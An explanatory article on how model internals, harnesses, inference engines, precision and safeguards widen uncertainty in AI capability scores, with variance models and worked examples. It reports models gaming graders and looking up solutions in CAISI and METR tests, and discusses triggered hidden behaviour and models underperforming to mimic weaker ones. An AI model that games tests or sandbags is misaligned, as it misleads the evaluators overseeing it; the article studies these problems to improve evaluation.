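# How unknown model internals and serving setup affect uncertainty in AI capability evaluations

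## What is tested when a named model is evaluated

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades the results and publishes a score under the model's name. The score might be the share of graduate-level science questions the model answered correctly, or the share of software faults it repaired. Most of the models evaluated are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Related tests measure how a model tends to behave, how well its protections withstand attack, or how much it helps a person with a task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes these from capability testing.

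Developers use capability scores to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing reliance on outside evaluators. Some developers also set risk thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which stricter handling begins. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. The company has restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. Buyers read the scores too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark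 Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Developers can miss a dangerous ability if a score is too low, or hold back a harmless product if it is too high.

The model name on an evaluation score refers to a set of weights, the learned numbers that define a trained model. Weights are stored in a file and produce output only when a program runs them on hardware. An agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, needs much more software. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access to a service that runs it. Anyone can download the file of an open-weight model, but many evaluators still pay a hosting company for access.

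### The path of one test item

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a made-up example in which an agent must fix a program whose login check mishandles empty passwords. The evaluation item consists of a description of the fault, a copy of the program in an isolated computing environment, and tests that check whether the login now rejects an empty password. Software that Anthropic calls the evaluation harness sets all this up, starts the attempt, records it and grades it.

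A second piece of software, the agent harness or scaffold, sits between the item and the model. It adds its own instructions, lists the tools the model may use (read a file, edit a file, run the tests) and controls how much of the earlier work is sent with each new request. The word "harness" causes confusion because it has two meanings. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces it to software testing, where a harness runs and observes tests, and finds that this sense is dominant in agent benchmarks. From here on, "harness" alone means the software that lets the model act.

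The harness sends its request to an API, the interface through which programs reach a model, along with settings such as how much the model may reason and how long its reply may be. The choice of interface also matters. The news site The Decoder describes an OpenAI interface that can keep a model's chain of thought from one step to the next, whereas a rival test setup discarded it after every action. In the login repair, a model whose chain of thought was discarded would have to work out again why it had opened a file.

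The request is then routed to a machine. An aggregator, which offers many models through one interface, passes it to one of several hosting companies, or providers. A developer's own service may also send some requests to a different model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the leaderboard for the Agents' Last Exam benchmark excluded nine tasks from the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 because those runs had used a fallback model. An evaluator who does not know about a fallback will attribute its results to the named model.

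Some services have filters that check the incoming request and the outgoing answer, and can block either. Between the filters, the inference engine (a program such as vLLM or SGLang) uses a template to turn the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, groups it with other customers' requests and runs it through the weights. This produces a probability for every possible next token. The engine picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The provider chooses the engine, the hardware and the numerical precision, and may lower the precision to save memory and time (quantization).

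Early in the task, the response is usually a tool call, such as a structured request to open the login file. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation through the same chain again. Some services also run their own tools, such as web search, before they reply. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or uses up its token budget, the most text it may read and write on the task.

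Finally, the grader runs the tests on the repaired program. It does not rely on the transcript, which can end with a report of success even when the login still fails. For tasks that are harder to check, the grader is often another language model with its own serving setup.

How much of this chain an outsider sees depends on whether the weights are public and on who runs them.

| Step | Closed model, developer's API | Open-weight model, rented from a provider | Open-weight model, evaluator's own machines |
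|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and harness | The evaluator's own, but not text the developer adds | The evaluator's own, but not text the provider adds | Everything |
| API settings | The values sent, not whether each took effect | The values sent, not whether each took effect | The values sent and their effect |
| Routing | A model name, sometimes notice of a fallback | The provider's name, if the aggregator reports it | No outside routing |
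| Filters | Refusals and blocks, often without a cause | Refusals and blocks, often without a cause | Refusals trained into the weights, plus any filter the evaluator adds |
| Inference engine and precision | Only what the developer discloses | Only what the provider discloses | Everything |
| Weights | Output text, sometimes token probabilities | A public file, presumably the one in use | The file in use, though seldom its full training history |
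| Tool calls | Those the harness runs; the service's own only if it reports them | Those the harness runs; the service's own only if it reports them | All |
| Grader | The evaluator's own | The evaluator's own | The evaluator's own |

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, makes a similar distinction between the benchmark setup, which evaluators control, and access to the model, which they control much less. Models with public weights deserve more suspicion than they usually get when a provider runs them, because the public weights don't guarantee what is running. Epoch AI notes that methods for detecting a provider's quantization require a correct local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's engine, and settings such as the random seed that not every provider exposes.

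### The parts of a configuration

The full set of conditions behind a score is the configuration. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, writes the system under test as a tuple of eight parts:

$$S = \langle m, r, p, e, \Omega, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}, H \rangle$$

Here $m$ is the model with its exact revision, $r$ the serving route (the provider, and which fallbacks are off), $p$ the numerical precision and $e$ the reasoning effort. $\Omega$ covers the limits on context, reply length, images and tool calls. $\mathcal{T}$ is the implementation of the tools, $\mathcal{C}$ the required output format and $H$ the evaluation harness. On this definition, changing any one of them changes the system under test. The protocol therefore includes no ranking of models as such. According to the protocol, no model-only number exists for half of its systems, and for the other half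 it would be "a reference serving configuration reported under a model's name."

The tuple has no separate place for safeguards, which matter a great deal when the tasks are dangerous. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists safeguards alongside the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and its harness. It also adds the budget, which covers tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost.

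### Three questions, one number

People use the same score to answer questions that call for different configurations. One question is what the weights can do at their best. Answering it takes elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best relevant performance through prompts, tools, compute or further training. The evaluator picks the strongest credible harness, allows a generous budget and, with the developer's help, may switch off the safeguards. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the same weights could achieve under a better configuration. Nobody observes this gap directly, because the better configuration may be one that nobody has tried. Evaluators can also go too far by tuning prompts on the items that will go into the final score, which fits the setup to the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science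 counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Someone deciding whether to buy or permit a deployed product needs a test with the filters, default instructions and usual limits in place. If the product refuses a task, the refusal is a valid finding about the product but weak evidence that the model's weights lack the ability. OpenAI's playbook separately addresses whether the safeguards withstand a determined attacker, which the tester needs a strong attack harness to assess.

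Comparing two models requires the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. But a shared harness may lack a feature that one of the models needs.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to run it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, the organisation's benchmark of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. The standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves Astra's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. Its best run with the second harness, at a lower reasoning setting, reached 99.9%. ARC Prize cannot read the preserved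 reasoning that raised the score.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws a stronger conclusion than these figures support. Both runs used the same weights, and the harness can't solve the puzzles without a capable model. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra's weights can do. It would be a mistake, though, to compare it with another model's score from the standard harness and conclude that Astra is more capable.

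### Time horizons

Percentages on one benchmark do not carry over to another, so the nonprofit evaluator METR reports a time horizon instead: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a suite of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In its simplest form the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

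$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls away and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $P(h) = 1/2$. The 80% horizon is shorter, at $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two. Neither figure is the time the model itself spends working, which may be minutes.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes how time horizons are measured, objecting that the tasks are unrealistically tidy and that the human timings come from a very small and unrepresentative sample. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that fitting a time horizon requires tasks that the model fails, so a model that solves some of the hardest tasks leaves little to bound the estimate from above. Like any other score, a time horizon applies to a particular configuration. METR uses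 a small set of shared harnesses within each batch of estimates, which makes its figures best suited to comparison.

### Levels of access

Evaluators describe their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs, sometimes with the model's chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. For example, a grey-box evaluator can see that a model gives the right multiple-choice letter a probability of 0.7, while a black-box evaluator would have to estimate this by asking the question many times and counting the right answers. White-box access is full access to the weights and to the activations, the intermediate values the network computes as it runs.

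*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the levels of access as cumulative and adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, logs and documentation. It reports that in practice outsiders often get only a black-box API, at the developer's discretion. Papers use the access labels differently, so a label alone can mislead. For example, in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but cannot see inside the model.

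None of these access levels determines which configuration is tested. A developer can give a black-box tester a version of the model without trained refusals and with the filters off. That tester may learn more about dangerous abilities than someone who gets token probabilities from the product with its safeguards on. An evaluator who has downloaded an open-weight model has white-box access to that copy, but only black-box access to the same model on a rented service.

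### Hidden parts can raise a score or lower it

Many of the unknowns in an evaluation, though not all, make a model's measured ability lower than its true ability. Reduced precision, a faulty template or a reply cut off early can reduce the number of correct answers, and a grader that marks refusals as failures makes a cautious model look less capable than it is.

Other hidden parts push the score up. A service might search the web or run code before it answers, and evaluators would credit the result to the weights. It might also make several attempts in parallel and return the best. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, which Anthropic and others call pass@k. At $p = 0.3$ and $k = 5$ it is 83%. To reach that rate, the service would need to recognise a successful attempt, which is hard unless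 the task comes with tests. This case is hypothetical, but evaluators could not rule it out from the output text alone.

Whether a component of the serving setup causes error depends on whether the evaluation is meant to measure the weights or the product. Undisclosed parallel attempts are a legitimate part of the product, but they inflate an estimate of what the weights achieve in a single try. A filter that blocks a login repair because the repair resembles an attack makes the estimate for the weights too low while leaving the estimate for the product correct.

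## How missing information widens a capability estimate

A test score depends on the weights $w$, the serving stack $s$ (hardware, inference engine, precision and routing), the harness $h$, the token budget $b$ and the safeguards $g$, which here include any filters. Write the expected score as

$$\mu(w, s, h, b, g),$$

the share of tasks the model would complete on average, over many runs and over all tasks of the kind in the test. An evaluation estimates $\mu$ at one setting of these variables.

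For questions of misuse, what counts is the best configuration that a particular person or group could put together. Let $R_a$ be the set of configurations that an actor $a$ can reach. The model's capability for that actor is then

$$C_a(w) = \max_{(s,h,b,g)\,\in\,R_a} \mu(w,s,h,b,g).$$

A student with a chat subscription has a small $R_a$, limited to one serving stack with the safeguards on and a modest budget. A well-funded team with its own copy of the weights can remove the filters, write a harness for the task and run the model for days. It can also fine-tune the model (train the weights further), in which case the maximum also covers every altered set of weights the team could produce.

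Evaluators therefore have to decide whose capability they are estimating. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends matching the elicitation effort to the actor's technical sophistication and registering that choice before the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar commitment from a developer, to extrapolate its elicitation resources to those of the relevant actors. The assessment gives the developer 75% on this criterion and recommends giving more detail on the resources the developer assumes those actors have. Without that detail, the contents of $R_a$ are undefined and nobody can check whether the tests came near its maximum.

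### Why a score is usually a lower bound

If the actor could reach the configuration that the evaluator tested, the expected score in the test cannot exceed $C_a$. This holds regardless of how language models work, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any one of its members.

A model's measured score can be far below what it can achieve with a different harness. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited only 5% of a class of memory errors. With a new harness called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt each and all of them when it could try several times.

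Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because no principled method shows when elicitation is complete. For misuse, however, they concede that only the abilities that human actors can draw out matter. If an evaluator gets more out of the model than anything in $R_a$ would, the evaluator's best result is an upper bound for that actor. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. The evaluator's advantage also shrinks if the weights leak, because attackers can then use the same methods.

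Four things can break the lower bound.

Cheating is the most familiar source of uncertainty. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes solution contamination, where a model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. In CAISI's logs, models looked up walkthroughs for hacking exercises and crashed servers with generic attacks instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The estimate can depend heavily on how such cases are scored. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted detected cheating as failure. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The lower figure is the safer lower bound, but it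 may be too low because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

Contamination of the training data has a similar effect. A model that saw the tasks and their answers in training may do much better on those tasks than on new ones, while $\mu$ describes performance across the whole population of tasks.

An undisclosed tool, such as web search, can put the tested configuration outside $R_a$, because someone with stolen weights might not have that tool. Testing with the safeguards off also puts the configuration outside an ordinary customer's $R_a$, but the evaluator does this deliberately and knows the direction of the error.

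The last problem is that picking the best of several noisy results gives a score that is too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a short proof. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one score is at most $x$, the probability that the best of $N$ independent scores is at most $x$ is $F(x)^N$, which is smaller than $F(x)$ wherever $F(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if ten harnesses each had a true score of 60% and were each tested on a separate set of 200 tasks, the best result would be about 65% on average. If all ten were tested on the same tasks, their errors would be partly correlated and the inflation would be smaller.

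*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect on real leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, two of 173 systems tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. An evaluator who tries many harnesses can remove this luck from the winner's score by choosing the winner on some of the tasks and scoring it on the rest. The resulting score still does not show how well the model would perform with harnesses that nobody tried.

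### Tasks, runs and configurations

The tasks in a test are a sample from a larger pool, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. This is sampling error. Results also vary between runs, because the engine picks tokens partly at random and a model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, relates the two through the law of total variance (variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread):

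$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

Here $A$ is the result on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$. The term $\operatorname{Var}_x[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]]$ measures how much the model's average success differs between questions, and $\mathbb{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$ measures how much its result on the same question varies between runs. Repeated runs reduce the error from variation between runs, but only more questions reduce the error from differences between questions.

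In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so repetition had little random variation to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by no more than 23% for any model. These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low randomness setting, and repeats would probably narrow the interval more at a higher setting. Zhou and colleagues also show that treating five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems.

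Repeated runs do little for the precision of one model's score but can greatly improve a comparison between two similar models. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that run-to-run noise typically exceeds the noise from question sampling, because most of the variation in question difficulty cancels out in such comparisons.

None of this touches the uncertainty about the configuration. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026), a proposal for spreading evaluations over many independent machines, applies the same law with the execution setup $C$ as the random quantity:

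$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}_C[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid C)] + \operatorname{Var}_C(\mathbb{E}[S \mid C]).$$

$\operatorname{Var}_C(\mathbb{E}[S \mid C])$ measures how much the average score $S$ varies between setups $C$. An evaluator who uses only one harness and one provider can't estimate this variation from the test results. A hundred repeated runs could agree to within a point and still all be ten points too low.

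Even an evaluator who varies the setup may not detect a difference on a small benchmark. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and randomness settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. This result is weak evidence that the settings make no difference, because a test of that size is too small to detect a real effect of a few points.

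### Splitting the variance with a mixed model

Statisticians estimate these sources separately with mixed models. A mixed model combines fixed effects, which the analyst wants to know individually, with random effects, which the analyst treats as draws from a population. For pass-or-fail results a simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ijr}=1)}{1-P(Y_{ijr}=1)} = \theta_j - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim N(0,\sigma_d^2),$$

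where $Y_{ijr}$ is the result of run $r$ of model $j$ on question $i$, $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side is the log of the odds of success, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1.

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends separating two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions the test could have included, and its interval is wider because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that mixed models gave correct estimates of generalized accuracy with tighter intervals than simpler methods. Mixed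 models require more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, gives an example of separating run-to-run variation from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models' results varied less between runs of the same question, but more from question to question, on the table problems than on the logic problems. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favor new questions for the tables and repeats for the logic problems.

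That split covers questions and runs. Harnesses and serving stacks can enter the same kind of model as further random effects. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, does this for prompts and counts each harness as a variant of the prompt. Leaving out interactions, such as a harness that helps only on certain tasks, the variance of a score is roughly

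$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NR} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{harness}}}{H} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{serving}}}{K}$$

for $N$ tasks, $R$ runs per task, $H$ harnesses and $K$ serving stacks. With one harness and one serving stack, the last two terms keep their full size however many tasks the evaluator adds. Messing's simulations show the consequence: ordinary 95% intervals contain the true value less and less often as the test grows, because they shrink around an estimate that is still off.

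The largest source of variance differs greatly between benchmarks. On a safety benchmark scored by language models, Messing traced 43.8% of the variance to the choice of judge and under 0.5% to the wording of the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with an answer key, the questions accounted for about 80%. Neither test involves an agent, so these results don't measure how much variance the harness adds.

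The method also requires all the variants to measure the same thing, so Messing asks that the task, the answer format and the level of reasoning stay constant across them. Two harnesses that differ only in the wording of their instructions probably qualify. A harness with a debugger and one without are harder to treat as draws from a single population, so their scores are better reported separately.

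### A worked example

Take an invented model that completes 60% of 200 independent tasks, with one run per task. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, which is about 7 points. With a single run per task, this figure already covers both the luck of the task sample and the luck of the run.

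Now suppose that scores vary between reasonable harnesses with a standard deviation of 5 points and between serving stacks with one of 3 points, and that the two are independent. Variances of independent errors add, so the combined standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3.5^2 + 5^2 + 3^2} \approx 6.8$$

points and the interval grows to about 13 points either side. Ten times as many tasks would cut the sampling part from 3.5 points to 1.1, yet the interval would only fall to about 12. Running the original 200 tasks with five harnesses would do more. It divides the harness variance by five and brings the interval to about 10, as an estimate of the average over harnesses.

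Assuming that harness and serving errors are independent can understate the uncertainty, because a serving stack that garbles tool calls will lower scores most in a harness that relies on tools. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would extend about 17 points on either side of the estimate.

The 5 and the 3 have to come from experiments on other models or from judgement, because this test used only one harness and one serving stack. A reader should be able to see which source each number came from.

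Suppose a developer applies stricter handling to any model that scores 70% or more. A normal curve centred on 60% puts about 0.2% of its probability above that threshold if it includes only sampling error, and about 7% if it also includes the harness and serving terms.

Even 7% may be too low for a decision about misuse. The calculation assumes that the tested harness is equally likely to be better or worse than average, and it describes a typical configuration, whereas $C_a$ is a maximum. Someone who tried ten harnesses from the same population and could tell which worked best would, on average, score about 7.7 points above the population's mean, or close to 68% if that mean is 60%.

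### Interval bounds

An evaluator may have no good reason to choose any particular probability distribution for the unknowns. The alternative is to state only how large each effect could be. Say that a better harness could add anything from 0 to 15 points, and a larger budget anything from 0 to 10. Leaving sampling error aside for the moment,

$$60 \le C_a \le 60 + 15 + 10 = 85.$$

This statement gives no reason to think 61% is more likely than 84%. The 70% threshold lies inside the range, so the test cannot show that the model is below it.

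Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but don't determine its value. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), which uses such ranges to choose treatments, notes that they keep some width even when the distribution of the observed data is fully known. Similarly, running infinitely many tasks under the tested configuration would still leave the invented model's range at 60% to 85%.

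| Assumptions | Range for the score | Against a 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, configuration fixed | 53% to 67% | Below |
| 200 tasks, harness and serving vary at random | 47% to 73% | Crosses it |
| 2,000 tasks, harness and serving vary at random | 48% to 72% | Crosses it |
| Possible gains of 15 and 10 points, no sampling error | 60% to 85% | Crosses it |
| The same gains, with sampling error from 200 tasks | 53% to 92% | Crosses it |

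Bounds also show what evidence would resolve the question. To conclude that the model's capability is below 70%, the evaluator would have to show that the untested gains total less than 10 points, or about 3 points after allowing for sampling error. Adding tasks would reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty about the untested gains. A run at the larger budget would replace an assumed gain with a measured one, leaving only the harness to investigate. If the score rose to 64%, the range would become 64% to 79% before sampling error.

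One weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose the limits of 15 and 10 points. Judging by the GPT-4 Turbo case, a realistic limit on the gain from a new harness might be 60 points or more, which would make the upper bound useless. Adding the limits together can also make the upper bound too low. A larger budget may help only a harness that can use it, in which case the two improvements together would add more than the sum of their separate gains.

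A mixed model needs the same kind of outside knowledge, but more of it, because it requires a whole distribution. It suits a buyer who wants to know how a product will perform across ordinary setups, when an evaluator can sample several of them. Bounds are better for judging whether a model crosses a threshold for a dangerous ability, because that depends on how well the most capable relevant actor could do, and that actor will not pick a harness at random.

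### Formal limits of black-box evaluation

Everything so far assumes that the model performs as well as it can in any configuration. Two papers from 2026 prove limits on what a tester can learn from outputs alone when a model may behave differently outside the test.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves harmfully only on inputs with some hidden trigger. A trigger turns up with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in the test and at least $\delta$ in real use. Let $L$ be how much worse the model behaves on triggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator draws $m$ test inputs at random, sees the outputs and estimates the risk in real use. Whatever method the evaluator uses, for either this model or a safe one the expected error is at least

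$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If one test input in a thousand contains the trigger, half of real inputs do, and $L = 1$, then 200 tests leave an error of at least 10 percentage points. With 3,000 tests, this lower bound falls below one point, so more testing can reduce the error in this case. But if the trigger never occurs in the test, $\varepsilon = 0$ and the lower bound stays at 12.5 points for any number of tests $m$. A harness that the evaluator never tries could act as such a trigger.

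The proof assumes that the safe and unsafe models give identical outputs on every input without the trigger, that the evaluator samples passively, and that the evaluator cannot see real use. The first assumption is the least realistic. Running a fixed benchmark once through an API comes close to passive sampling, but testers who look for weaknesses choose their inputs deliberately, and developers can often read usage logs. Srivastava says that the result concerns worst-case models and does not imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers.

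Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that if a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, it can copy the weaker model's behaviour exactly. If it does, an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish the two, however many tests they run. A low score is therefore always consistent with a stronger model performing below its ability.

This result requires a model's reply to depend only on the current input, with no memory of earlier tests. Separate API calls to a model without stored memory roughly satisfy this, if the random seed counts as part of the input. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable rule for choosing replies exists. To follow that rule, the model would have to know how the weaker model behaves on every input, including its mistakes, and be able to compute the same replies. Mahran cites experiments in which van der Weij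 and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate a weaker model's pattern of abilities. The match was only approximate, which can leave differences for an evaluator to find. Real evaluators may also be able to inspect activations or fine-tune the weights, which the theorem does not cover.

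## Inference software and numerical precision

The worked example above assumed that scores vary between serving stacks with a standard deviation of 3 points. Researchers have measured the real differences on open-weight models, where they can keep the weights fixed and change only the software that runs them. Most such changes move a score by a few points at most, but one moved it by 16.6 points.

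### How the same weights give different answers

Computers round after every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models run in. BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it adds 0.0027 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and it rounds to 1 again after adding 0.0016. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

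A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token. Kernels, the small programs that do this work on a GPU, split each long sum into parts and add the parts up in parallel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the size of the batch, which is the group of requests the engine processes together. Batch size varies with the load on the server, and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company whose analysis Willison quotes, considers this the main reason hosted models give varying answers. An evaluator who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get slightly different numbers because other customers' traffic changed between the two requests.

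Numerical differences between setups usually have no visible effect, because the most probable token is far ahead of the next one. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but under another setup "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Many people assume this gives the same text every time. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts diverge after the first different token, and the final answers may differ too.

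Small numerical differences have more chances to change a model's answer when it writes a long chain of thought. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.2 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The standard deviation stayed under 2 points for the two models that don't write long chains of thought. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers are enough to produce a standard deviation of 9.2 points.

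### Serving features that change the arithmetic or the prompt

Quantization rounds a model's weights. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, which the engine multiplies by a scale shared across a group of weights. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), 4-bit quantization shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model's weights from 140 GB to 35 GB, so they fit on one GPU instead of two. Even switching between two 16-bit formats can change a model's output. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, which has finer steps, on six small models and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs.

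The key-value cache can have a different numerical precision from the model's weights. For each token, the model computes two sets of intermediate numbers, the keys and values, which the engine stores in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every later token. The cache takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation, and some providers store it in 8 bits. An evaluator who has confirmed that the weights are in 16 bits may still be testing a model with a less precise cache. Prefix caching reuses the stored keys and values when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one.

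Speculative decoding saves time by using a fast method, often a small draft model, to predict the next few tokens. The large model checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those it would have produced. With exact arithmetic, greedy output would be the same with or without speculative decoding. In practice, checking several tokens at once changes how the kernels group their sums, and the resulting rounding differences can change the output.

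A chat template inserts the markers that show where the instructions, the user's message and the reply begin. If an engine adds or drops one of these markers, the model gets a different prompt from the one the evaluator wrote, regardless of rounding.

### The largest measured shift between engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines, using the Hugging Face transformers library as the reference implementation. They ran five open-weight models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks. All runs used greedy decoding and the same 16-bit precision and GPU type. They sent one request at a time, which rules out batch effects, and applied the chat templates themselves.

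The 16.6-point shift occurred with DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level maths problems. The model scored 78.47% with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular engine for running models on personal computers. Ollama had added a start-of-text token to the prompt, even though the researchers had configured it not to change the prompt. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty by default, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points, probably because a maths solution has to repeat its numbers. Together, the two gains exceed the 16.6-point gap, so the effects must overlap.

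Much of this was avoidable, since vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp all scored within 0.25 points of the reference on the same test. LMDeploy scored about 5 points lower, and nearly all of that difference came from another hidden start token. The GSM8K score of Qwen3 4B, whose template has no such token, varied by only 0.38 points across all the engines. Across all 20 pairs of model and benchmark, the median gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring engines was about 3.3 points.

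Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, also found that prompt handling can matter more than arithmetic. They ran a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with greedy decoding, first directly and then through LangChain, a library that adds its own prompt formatting. Scores differed by an average of 4.9 points across 14 metrics, even though the weights and the engine were the same. When each framework used its default settings, the choice of framework accounted for about 39% of the variance in scores.

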